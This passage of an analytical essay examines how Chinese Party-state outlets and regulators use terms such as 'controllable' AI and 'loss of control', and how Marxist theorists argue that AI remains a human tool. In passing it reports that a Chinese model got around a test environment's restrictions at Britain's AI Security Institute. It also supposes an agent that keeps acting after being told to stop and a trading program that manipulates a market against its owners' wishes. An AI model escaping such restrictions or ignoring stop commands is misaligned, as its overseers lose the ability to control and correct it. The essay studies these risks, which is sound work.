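# How Chinese Party-State Ideological Institutions Frame AI Control and Catastrophic Risk

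## The institutions that set out the Party's line on AI

The Chinese Communist Party has a large network of institutions to develop its official positions, teach them to officials and explain them to the public. These include Party colleges, Party journals, newspapers and state research academies. In the past few years they have published a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether people can keep control of it, whether a machine could be conscious, and which of its dangers deserve attention first. Foreign analysts read these publications for clues to how China's leaders see AI, and such clues matter more now that the US and Chinese governments have begun discussing it with each other.

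The texts differ widely in authority. Some have the top leadership's approval, while others are newspaper articles that give one professor's opinion.

### Who publishes, and for whom

The Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, holds formal authority in the Party. The Politburo, two dozen senior officials under General Secretary Xi Jinping, exercises day-to-day power. The Central Propaganda Department supervises the press on the Committee's behalf. The State Council is the government's cabinet.

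| Institution | What it is | Answers to | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Party School | The highest college for Party officials; publishes the newspaper *Study Times* | Central Committee | Officials, Party theorists |
| *Qiushi* | The Party's theoretical journal, twice a month | Central Committee | Officials, Party theorists |
| *People's Daily* | The Central Committee's newspaper | Central Committee, through the Propaganda Department | Officials, then the public |
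| Xinhua | The state news agency | State Council; the Propaganda Department steers its coverage | Other media, the public |
| *Guangming Daily* | A national newspaper on culture, education and theory | Propaganda Department | Academics, teachers |
| *Global Times* | A commercial tabloid | *People's Daily* | A mass readership, foreigners |
| *China Daily* | The main English-language newspaper | Propaganda Department | Foreigners |
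| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | The state's main research body for the humanities and social sciences | State Council | Scholars, officials |

The Washington think tank CSIS describes *People's Daily* as the designated platform for the Party's official views. Clyde Yicheng Wang, a political scientist, has interviewed editors at official outlets. His *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, ranks *People's Daily* at the top with Xinhua and the state broadcaster's news service. *Guangming Daily* is one level down and *Global Times* lower still. *Global Times* has to earn its own money, though *People's Daily* can tell it what to write about. Its low standing is part of what makes it useful to the propaganda system, which can leave unclear whether the paper's attacks on foreign governments reflect what the state intends.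 One employee told Wang that if the restrictions on a printed newspaper are at nine or ten, those on its social media accounts are at four or five.

State-linked think tanks are partly outside this system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, produces technical reports on AI governance. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University is more involved in diplomacy. In February 2025, CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, exchanged definitions of nine AI risk terms at an unofficial dialogue in Munich, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

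Regulators and security organs also publish on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues requirements that companies have to meet, whereas essays in *Qiushi* are not binding. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) describes one of the regulator's standards, released in March 2025. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values". Companies must file a model with the regulator before they can legally launch it.

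Still, the boundary is not always clear. Colville places the Cyberspace Administration directly under the Central Propaganda Department, and the regulator publishes newspaper commentaries under its own pen name. But it also regularly publishes separate risk documents. In September 2026 alone, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a warning from the regulator about loss of control and biological risks, and then a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding risk document. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, is a State Council ministry with a narrower concern. Its minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI as a threat to Party rule.

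### How much weight a text carries

Alice Miller, who analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990, sorted Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative ones, as 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* explains. The scheme was first used to grade statements about American policy in Asia, so it may not fully fit AI. Still, the basic idea applies well, and most texts on AI fall somewhere on the scale.

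Xi's speeches carry the most authority. The best example is his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he referred to "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Speeches at this level are easy to recognise because everyone lower in the hierarchy repeats them. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018 according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders soon made public declarations in line with Xi's remarks.

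Central Committee documents rank next, after the leader's speeches, though the order is debatable because a resolution binds officials more formally, while the speeches supply much of the wording. In July 2024 the Committee's third plenum, one of the main meetings on the political calendar, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought this line was potentially significant. A reader can identify such a document by its collective author and the official study guide that follows it. Xi co-edited the guide to the plenum's resolution, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

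The source of a commentary is harder to identify when an institution publishes it under a pen name. In October 2025 *People's Daily* ran eight articles on the economy under the pen name Zhong Caiwen. China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025) traces the name to writing groups at the Propaganda Department and the Party's commission for economic affairs. Many of these names are puns, such as "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China". *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* collates more than twenty writing teams and treats their names as a code. Party insiders can work out which office is behind a commentary that outsiders attribute to a journalist.

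On AI, the main example is Wen Ping's essay *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), published in *Qiushi* on 15 July 2026. The newsletter Sinocism, which published an English version, marks "Wen Ping" as a commentary pen name. But China Media Project does not include it among the *People's Daily* pen names it decodes, and it is unclear which office, if any, is behind it. Even well-known pen names are hard to grade. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) records that the China scholar Michael Swaine first graded the pen name Zhong Sheng as quasi-authoritative, then in a later paper moved it down to the upper end of the non-authoritative sources.

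Signed articles rank below anything that a committee has written or approved, and it is worth checking who wrote them. On 25 May 2026, *Study Times* printed a long front-page article about AI and Chinese scholarship, *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang Donggang is the Party secretary of Renmin University in Beijing, not a teacher at the Central Party School. The risks he lists mostly concern scholarship: researchers who depend on algorithms lose some of their own judgement, machine-written text reduces originality, and scholars with better technical access pull further ahead of the rest.

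The same article's front-page placement in the school's newspaper suggests that the editors found its argument sound and timely, but a university official's signature does not make it a Party decision. Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion, therefore goes too far in reading it as a sign that the Party was setting a line for officials and academics to follow. The same caution applies to a late 2025 *Study Times* article calling on the authorities to strengthen "value guidance over algorithms". *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025) identifies the article's writer as Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department.

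Five web searches for signed articles on AI risk by party-school faculty, in *Study Times*, or in party-school journals found none. The searches did not cover the journals' archives, so such articles may well exist.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral candidate in politics and law at the Central Party School, asks readers to imagine an AI "Chernobyl" in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), published in the academic journal *China Soft Science*. He argues that ordinary risk management covers only how a danger develops and what harm results. For AI he would add an earlier stage to examine the agent that creates the danger and a later one to deal with what future generations inherit. His worst case is an AI that breaks out of human control, after which values, science and social order collapse together. He thinks planners should treat this as certain to happen, not as a remote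 probability.

His remedies include physical cut-off devices that do not depend on the algorithm, a worldwide mechanism for freezing similar systems once one of them becomes dangerous, and lifelong liability for developers. He also proposes a profession modeled on the "Wallfacers" of Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* science-fiction trilogy, whose members would live entirely apart from AI so that no machine could learn how they think. He concedes that this may sound like science fiction. The title page names the Central Party School only because he is a student there, so the paper does not establish the school's own view.

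Interviews with experts carry the least authority. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts from a conversation about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in most fields) between Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a *People's Daily* commentator. An editor's note above the text says that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), an interview with the engineer Wu Hequan, carries the same disclaimer. Neither interview is therefore evidence of an official position. But the interviews, and the choice of the words "Better slow than sorry" for Zeng's headline, do show what editors at a state newspaper were willing to print.

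### Anquan, loss of control, catastrophic risk

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate harm, so translators have to choose one word or use both. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* keeps both, separated by a slash. The English version of TC260's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* uses "safety" in its title and "safety and security risks" in its text.

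This ambiguity makes commitments on AI *anquan* hard to interpret. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the pledge as a surprising agreement between Chinese and Western developers about safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville objected in his China Media Project article that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the Cyberspace Administration's standard, which lists political offences first among the risks. The two readings are compatible, because the word covers both the risk that a model helps a terrorist and the risk that it gives an answer about Taiwan that the Party considers wrong, and a company can sincerely promise to prevent both. The pledge alone doesn't show which of these risks the signatories had in mind.

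"Loss of control" (失控) had no settled meaning in Chinese writing on AI as late as December 2025, when Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) proposed one. It says control is lost when a system fails to run according to the goals people intended, or when people can no longer effectively supervise it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so the term covers a warehouse robot that strays from its route, even if a worker can switch it off immediately. The glossary also has an entry for losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger comes from extremists using AI rather than from the AI's own behavior. Readers of official texts therefore have to check whether the term refers to a malfunction, a misuse or a machine that has escaped its operators.

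Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of humanity permanently losing control of its future, whatever the cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) reserves the narrower term "existential" for a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as extinction would. A plague that killed a hundred million people but left civilisation standing would be catastrophic without being existential. Chinese scholars don't share one vocabulary either. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, finds that superintelligence has prompted philosophers to discuss an "existential problem", social scientists an "ontological risk" and natural scientists a "catastrophic risk".

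### What public texts can and cannot show

The leadership chose to make all of this evidence public. Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that before the Shanghai keynote, Xi's most substantive remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them. Outsiders cannot see internal reports or classified briefings at all.

Miller, writing for the Hoover Institution, defends the close reading of official media anyway, arguing that its premises still hold. Wang's interviews for the Australian Institute of International Affairs give her some support. Editors told him that every line in an official newspaper should have a source, ideally a leader's speech or an earlier article in *People's Daily*. If so, a phrase with no precedent is unlikely to be an accident, and Xi's first use of "loss of control" deserved the attention it got. The same practice means that articles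 repeating a speech add almost no evidence beyond the speech itself.

Translation can introduce errors into these sources. Sinocism's version of the *Qiushi* essay is labelled "Translated by Claude", an AI model, with human editing afterwards. An unofficial English site for the Academy of Social Sciences' Marxism Research Network has two articles that open with the same Politburo session. Li's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* places the session in the current Politburo's term. Lan's *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* dates it to April 2015, ten years too early, and the English text alone doesn't show whether the author or the translator made the mistake. A "safety" that should have been "security" is harder to catch than a wrong date, so any argument that depends on a single English word needs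 to be checked against the Chinese.

Foreign readers also introduce distortion when they pick out the most striking passage. Grey quotes Zhao's sentence about steering algorithms toward socialist values, then predicts credit scores and job searches that reward ideological conformity, though the quoted sentence mentions neither.

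## What official texts mean by "controllable" AI

The Chinese word 可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable", but officials use it for several different demands, sometimes in one document. It is the last term in the standard official formula on AI, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi used the formula in October 2018 at the Politburo's first study session on AI (translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI*, 2018), and again in April 2025 and July 2026. The official English version of his Shanghai keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), translates the formula as "safe, secure and controllable". Xi did not define "controllable" on any of these occasions.

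In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati suggests that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The documents themselves support a slightly different list:

- **Operational control**: people can correct a system or stop it.
- **Political control**: the Party can govern what a system says and does in society.
- **Self-reliant control** (自主可控): China commands the chips, software and supply chains that AI depends on.

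Cybersecurity matters to all three, since an intruder could take over a system, change its output or exploit a weakness in foreign hardware.

### Stopping and correcting a system

Official texts describe operational control most plainly. In September 2021 a state committee on AI governance published a set of norms, available in English as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under "controllability and trustworthiness", the committee gave people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction and to "terminate AI system operations at any time". It also called for AI to be "always under human control". CSET notes that the norms contain no penalties or means of enforcement.

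Chinese diplomats took up the same idea. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). Three months later, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave developers the duty to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace what it does.

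The most practical account of "controllable" AI comes from guidelines on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026. Sinocism's translation mentions tools to "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from non-compliant agent behavior", four functions that an engineer could build and test. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the guidelines also sort decisions into those that must stay under direct human control, those an agent may take once a person has authorised it, and those it may take alone. The user keeps the final right to decide.

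Still, the word "non-compliant" (非合规) suggests a concern beyond machines that disobey. An agent can break a regulation while doing exactly what its user asked, and a tool that blocks it enforces the regulator's wishes against the user's.

### Governing what a system says

The evidence that "controllable" refers to political control is less direct and depends on context, because Xi has not defined the word as obedience to the Party. At the 2018 session, he called for AI to be controllable in the same sentence that asked officials to "safeguard the interests of the people and national security". Party doctrine treats political security, meaning the safety of Party rule and official ideology, as the foundation of national security, and Politburo members would have understood the connection.

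Regulators come closer to defining "controllable." The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes draft rules on interactive AI services that require providers to deploy "secure and controllable" technical safeguards. Under the same requirement, providers need content management technology and staff in proportion to their size. The regulator's March 2025 standard, which lists 31 risks, shows what content managers have to look for first. The draft rules also go beyond politics. They require a human operator to take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide or self-harm, which is operational control in the ordinary sense.

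Political control also includes using AI to govern. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on managing the internet. Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance* (2025) reports that Xi credited the Party with "consistently reinforcing mainstream values" online. The introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that he seems to think AI helps the Party control the internet more than it threatens that control. Other officials put more weight on the threat.

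### Commanding the technology

Self-reliant control has a fixed four-character phrase, 自主可控, so it is easy to spot in Chinese. English readers can miss it. Xi used the phrase in April 2025 when he called for a Chinese base of AI hardware and software, and the translations of that one sentence differ:

| Translation | 自主可控 |
|---|---|
| CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) | "autonomously controllable" |
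| CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) | "autonomous, controllable" |
| Lingua Sinica | "self-controlled" |
| DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* | "independent/indigenous and controllable" |

When Xi called for "autonomous, controllable" AI at the 2025 session, "autonomous" (自主) meant independent of troublesome foreign suppliers or interference, according to DigiChina's editors. The phrase does not refer to machines that act on their own and still obey. Xi already wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" in 2018. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the same forum, sees the 2025 wording as a direct response to American technology controls and to the fear of falling behind.

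The April 2025 report uses "controllable" twice, once in a paragraph about chips, where it refers to industrial policy, and once in a paragraph about risks. Only the second use is evidence of concern about safety.

### What Xi said, from April 2025 to July 2026

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's forum that China's leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They also thought it unusual for such a high-level text to include a whole paragraph on safety. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk found the three measures much more specific than earlier policy statements.

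Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed since 2018. The report doesn't mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. These readings are broadly compatible. Xi sounded more worried than before, but he didn't name a technology or describe a scenario, so it is hard to tell from the speech which kind of control he was worried about losing.

Arcesati believes that Xi warned about loss of control at a January 2026 Politburo session on future industries. Xinhua's official report, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), has only a call to "guard against related risks", so if Xi used the stronger term, Xinhua left it out.

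On 8 July 2026 Xi addressed a national meeting of scientists in Beijing. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full Chinese text. In the last of six points, he said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) was increasingly apparent. He wanted science and technology to be "safe and controllable" (安全可控), with clear ethical standards for AI and the life sciences and better protection for key facilities.

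Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), includes "security and controllability" but omits the sentence about the sword. The Chinese news report in Hubei Daily also omits that sentence from its summary of the same point, so it was more likely cut for length than to soften the speech for foreigners.

Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) presents Xi's line as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That probably overstates the change a little. Zhang Jun had used the image of a double-edged sword at the Security Council three years earlier, and the image implies benefits as well as harms. Xi was also speaking of frontier technologies in general. The phrase "increasingly apparent" does look new. It describes the harms as already visible, and Xi put it at the start of a passage about risk.

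Nine days later, in Shanghai, Xi called on countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the line prominence. The wording, however, closely matches the 2021 norms and the 2023 initiative, which Xi himself proposed. Other parts of the speech have a better claim to be new:

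- He distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati takes this as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the design of models, as opposed to harm that follows from their use.
- He asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控), a term that state risk documents develop in more detail.
- He gave safety a prominent place. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group recalls in DigiChina's forum that leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it in a brief list with other topics.

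Xi also called AI a "trusted tool for humanity". That sentence is in the full Chinese text but not in an English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The two July speeches differ most on self-reliance. In Beijing, Xi urged scientists to speed up "high-level self-reliance" and to secure China's own supply of high-end research instruments. In Shanghai, before a foreign audience, he praised open source and cooperation, objected to "overstretching the national security concept", and did not use the term 自主可控. He said a good deal there about operational control and almost nothing about command of the technology.

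### Three test cases

The three senses are easier to keep apart with examples. Suppose that each of these systems works as described and has no other faults.

| System | Can people stop or correct it? | Can the Party govern it? | Does China command the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent on Chinese chips keeps placing orders after its user tells it to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot on Chinese chips does whatever its user asks, including writing criticism of the Party | Yes | No | Yes |
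| A well-behaved model, approved by the regulator, runs on American chips | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company that runs the shopping agent can still cut it off, only the user has lost control, and the failure is less serious than it looks. The May 2026 guidelines cover both user and company control by leaving final decisions to users and requiring developers to get better at blocking bad behaviour. A system that the company couldn't stop either would be a much bigger problem, and being made in China doesn't prevent it. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

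For the chatbot, the answer in the first column depends on what its maker intended. If a company trained the model to decline political questions and users got it to answer them anyway, the chatbot also fails on operational control, because the company failed to control its own product. The distinction is clearer with an openly available model that someone has deliberately retrained to answer anything. An engineer could reasonably call that model controllable because it follows instructions and stops when told, yet a Chinese regulator could also reasonably refuse to let it launch.

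A model that runs on American chips may work well for years, but Washington can block the next chip shipment or the software updates. The problem would be worse if the supplier could also switch the chips off remotely. Someone in another country could then stop the system at any moment, even though the system would meet the demand for a stop button.

### Whose control

That last example points to the main objection to the official language, which is that "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control. The 2021 norms and the agent guidelines give rights to users, while the 2023 initiative gives duties to developers. In Shanghai, Xi looked to laws, monitoring and emergency systems, which are government responsibilities. In his speech to the scientists, he placed authority higher still, calling for stronger "centralised and unified leadership" of science and technology by the Party's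 Central Committee.

These people will sometimes want different things. For example, a user might tell an agent to circulate an essay attacking the Party's leaders. The user has the final decision over what the agent does, but the provider has to manage content and the regulator that checks the provider answers to the Party, so the user will lose. A critic can fairly say that human control in such a case means Party control.

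The criticism is much weaker when applied to a system that nobody can stop. An AI that ignored every command from a power station's engineers would be as unwelcome to the Party as to the people living nearby. The Party also can't govern what a system says if no one can correct it. So officials can sincerely want a working stop button even though they also want censorship.

Defenders of the Chinese wording also reply that American texts leave the same question open. The "Human Control" principle in the Asilomar AI Principles, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, states that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, but does not specify which humans. When OpenAI announced a research team on superintelligence in 2023, it wanted superintelligent systems to follow "human intent" but did not specify whose.

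This is a good reply to anyone who treats the vagueness itself as a sign of bad faith, but it doesn't show that the two countries would resolve the vagueness in the same way. Americans who dislike how a company or an agency controls an AI system can sue, vote, publish their complaints or move to a competitor, though none of these is sure to work. Chinese users can also complain or switch products, but they have no lawful way to contest the Party's leadership.

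The same difficulty comes up when Xi speaks for humanity. In Shanghai he wanted "humanity's common values" to shape AI, and he warned that the technology should not erode any country's distinct culture. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan applies this to Taiwan, which is building its own language model, partly to depend less on Chinese models. The model uses local government data, Taiwanese ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

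## The Marxist argument that AI is a tool

Party theorists base the demand for human control on a claim about what machines are. People build machines to extend their own powers, so machines belong under people's command. The fullest recent statement of this view is Wen Ping's *Qiushi* essay of July 2026, *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*. The essay is short and doesn't set out its reasoning in steps, but its argument runs roughly like this:

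1. Machines are human powers in material form.
2. AI is a machine, however sophisticated, so it is embodied labour and an extension of human intellect.
3. A machine comes to dominate people only when people and their institutions let it.
4. Better institutions can therefore keep AI in its place as a tool.

The first two steps come from Marx. Wen Ping never states the third outright, but the fourth doesn't follow without it.

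### Marx on machinery

Marx wrote about machines in *Capital* (1867) and in earlier notebooks, the *Grundrisse*. In the notebooks, he observed that locomotives and telegraphs do not occur in nature and that people make them out of natural material. He called them "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", in a passage that Lan quotes. A power loom, for instance, incorporates what generations of weavers and engineers knew about weaving, and it works without them present.

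Marxists call this turning of a human ability into a thing objectification. Alienation occurs when the thing becomes a hostile power over its makers, as when a weaver has to keep up with the loom or lose her job. All making involves objectification, but it leads to alienation only under certain social conditions. Wen Ping needs this distinction to explain how AI can be human in origin and still threaten people.

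Marx used "general intellect" to mean a society's accumulated knowledge once it becomes a direct force in production. The idea suits large language models, since developers train them on the writings of millions of people. Liu Fangxi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, builds a theory on this idea in *Automatic Social Mechanical Brain* (2025). He distinguishes three instruments of intelligence. An individual brain produces thought automatically but belongs to one person. Writing belongs to society but can't produce anything by itself. A computer running AI is both social and automatic. He argues that people mistake AI for a non-human intelligence because it works by itself, but that it is still human because it is social.

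Zhang Donggang, a Party official, used the same concept from Marx in a front-page article for *Study Times* two months before the *Qiushi* essay. He calls AI one of the most active forms of today's "general intellect", but also writes that its role in scholarship "goes beyond the mere instrumental application of a tool". He means that AI changes what researchers study and what they accept as knowledge, for example by finding patterns in data that no theory predicted. He is not saying that AI has a will of its own.

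Marx's account of the factory is also difficult to apply to AI. *Capital* divides a developed machine into a motor, a transmission and a working tool. Liu Haijun, a professor of Marxism in Tianjin, points out in *The Civilising Role of Artificial Intelligence and Its Development Paradox* (2021) that AI adds a fourth part, a control device that senses, decides and adjusts. In Marx's factory, machinery had already moved people to the side of the production process, leaving them only the role of supervising and regulating it. The control device takes over much of that work too. Liu nevertheless welcomes this as the liberation of the brain after the liberation of the limbs.

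### The danger Wen Ping describes

Wen Ping worries first that, as predictions improve, people may stop using their own judgement and submit to what the algorithm produces. Their work may shrink to labelling data, and they may no longer be able to tell real images from fabricated ones. They may also come to see each other as user profiles and judge friendships by what they put in and get out.

The "deeper danger" in the essay is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question the decisions. People would then be "data nodes and objects of computation". A job applicant is already in this position when a screening system rejects them and nobody can explain why. The employer still controls the system, which works as intended, but the applicant has no say.

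Wen Ping's remedies fit this danger well, since all of them would help a rejected applicant. The essay calls for laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation. It also calls for ethics review from research through to use, ways to hold companies accountable, and public education on how algorithms work.

Zhang's article shows how hard it would be to apply Wen Ping's standard consistently. Zhang looks forward to algorithms that assess the originality and influence of research, and to universities using the accumulated data to evaluate their staff. Wen Ping worries about AI helping to distribute opportunity, but Zhang lists this use of it among the benefits. Zhang wants people to make these judgments together with the algorithms, which would protect scholars only if the people sometimes overrule the algorithm's score.

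Wen Ping does not discuss AI systems that deceive their developers, copy themselves or resist being switched off, or people who use AI to build weapons. The essay also doesn't use the term "loss of control", which Xi used in Shanghai two days later. These omissions may only reflect the fact that the essay is cultural commentary for officials. They may also follow from its argument. If AI is nothing but human labour and intellect in another form, it contains no separate agent that could resist people.

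### The Way and the implement

The essay's second foundation is classical Chinese thought. The *Book of Changes* distinguishes the Way (道), which is above physical form, from the implement (器), which is below it. Wen Ping reads this as a rule about technology, under which people get full use of the implement when the Way governs it but lose the Way when the implement takes its place. Here the Way roughly means purpose and moral understanding, and the implement means anything that serves them.

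Wen Ping's best illustration is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox by spirit instead of by sight, with the knife in his hand and the Way in his heart. The essay also quotes Confucius's remark that "the gentleman is not a vessel", in which "vessel" is the same character, 器, as "implement". A vessel has one function, while an educated person should have broad learning and virtue. Confucius is therefore warning people against becoming implements, which is close to Wen Ping's fear about workers who do nothing but label data.

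The contrast gives Chinese roots to an idea that otherwise comes from a German thinker. It also lets Wen Ping blame the worship of algorithms on "Western instrumental rationalism", the habit of judging everything by efficiency. Cook Ding needs his knife, which explains why the essay doesn't reject technology.

Comparing AI to a cook's knife, though, assumes that AI is a tool, which is the point in dispute. The cook makes every decision about where to cut, but an AI agent that plans a task makes many such decisions itself. Wang Qian (2026) offers an academic version of the same principle, "guiding Shu with Dao" (technique with the Way), and combines it with policy evaluation and periodic adjustment of the rules. This version is more useful because it requires people to keep checking whether the guidance is good.

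### The claim that harm comes from capitalist use

Marxist journals attribute harm to the capitalist use of machines, an explanation the *Qiushi* essay leaves out. In the early nineteenth century, English workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Marx thought they had attacked the wrong target. He wrote in *Capital* that machinery in itself shortens labour and makes the producers richer, but that its capitalist use lengthens the working day and makes them paupers.

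Yuan Wei, who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021) that AI can't rule people because it can't engage in practice, the Marxist term for purposeful activity that changes the world. He calls AI "machine 2.0" and says it has no aims, invents nothing beyond what its algorithm allows and doesn't know what it is doing. He concludes that every danger from AI must come from how people use it. Under capitalism, he expects mass unemployment, wider inequality, the sale of private data, and wars with intelligent weapons that could destroy humanity.

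Liu Fangxi calls it a "Luddite fallacy" to blame AI itself for such threats. He argues that talk of a new machine species turns a sociological problem into an ontological one by presenting a conflict among people as a conflict between people and another kind of being. As a result, in his view, the public worries about superintelligence and overlooks the few companies that own the machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* (2022), Wang Shuixing goes further and predicts that AI will end wage labour and the capitalist class, not humanity.

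Liu Haijun takes the risk of catastrophe more seriously than the others do. He writes that when capital uses AI to pursue profit, the probability of losing control of the technology "tends towards infinity", because capitalists in ruthless competition will ignore the interests of workers, of society and even of their own class. But he thinks the threat comes entirely from people. He argues that a robot has no interests of its own and so can't have a conflict of interest with humanity, and he asks why it would ever want to enslave anyone.

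This last step is weak because a system can work against people without having interests in Liu Haijun's sense. It only needs a goal that somebody gave it and a way of reaching it that those people would have forbidden. For example, a trading program with no interests of its own could meet its profit target by manipulating a market against its owners' wishes.

### Does socialism make AI safer?

Several of these scholars infer from the claim about capitalist use that socialism handles AI more safely. Yuan says China's system has resolved the major risks "at the root". Lan credits public ownership, a government that puts people's needs first, and the "successful harnessing of capital". These articles carry little official authority, but the inference is common enough to be worth testing.

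Part of the Marxist argument is sound. A company racing its rivals has a reason to cut testing short, whether or not one accepts Marxism. A state that owned or firmly controlled its developers could in principle order all of them to wait.

But China's AI developers include private companies that compete for customers and investors. Lan recognizes this, so he writes about harnessing capital instead of abolishing it. He would do this through government supervision, but capitalist governments can supervise companies too. The comparison therefore depends on which government supervises them better, which is an empirical question. Lan and Yuan reason from each system's supposed aims and don't compare the safety records of Chinese and Western developers.

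Lan's policy advice also counts against the inference. Yuan expected socialism to turn the jobs lost to AI into free time. Five years later, Lan warns of structural unemployment and asks for retraining and better unemployment insurance. These are sensible proposals that a European social democrat could also have made.

Public ownership doesn't prevent accidents either. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where a flawed design, unsafe operation and official secrecy led to the 1986 reactor explosion without any pressure from shareholders. Yuan concedes that AI could cause harm under socialism, but his example is individuals using it to attack each other. He calls such risks controllable and fairly easy to remove. He doesn't consider how a publicly owned system could fail even when everyone involved means well.

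Liu Haijun holds that countries without private ownership of the means of production would have no fundamental conflicts of interest. But Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. If two socialist states could come that close to a major war, socialism alone would probably not stop states from racing to build AI.

The argument supports only a narrower claim, that ownership affects who profits from AI and how hard developers push to release it. Ownership doesn't determine whether a finished system will do what its operators want. Wen Ping is more careful about this than the journals. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't mention capitalism or socialism, and it calls for ways to hold companies accountable, which implies that the abuse of AI is already a problem in China.

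### Yang Qingfeng's objection

The strongest objection within China comes from Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University. His *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025) directly challenges the view that AI is a tool. It appeared in *Social Sciences in China* (*Zhongguo Shehui Kexue*), a journal of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, about eight months before *Qiushi* restated that AI is a tool.

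His target is the "continuity thesis", according to which narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages in the steady improvement of one kind of thing. Yang compares AI's development to a rock with cracks in it that hasn't yet split, and he finds three breaks:

- **Technological:** AI changes from a tool into an agent.
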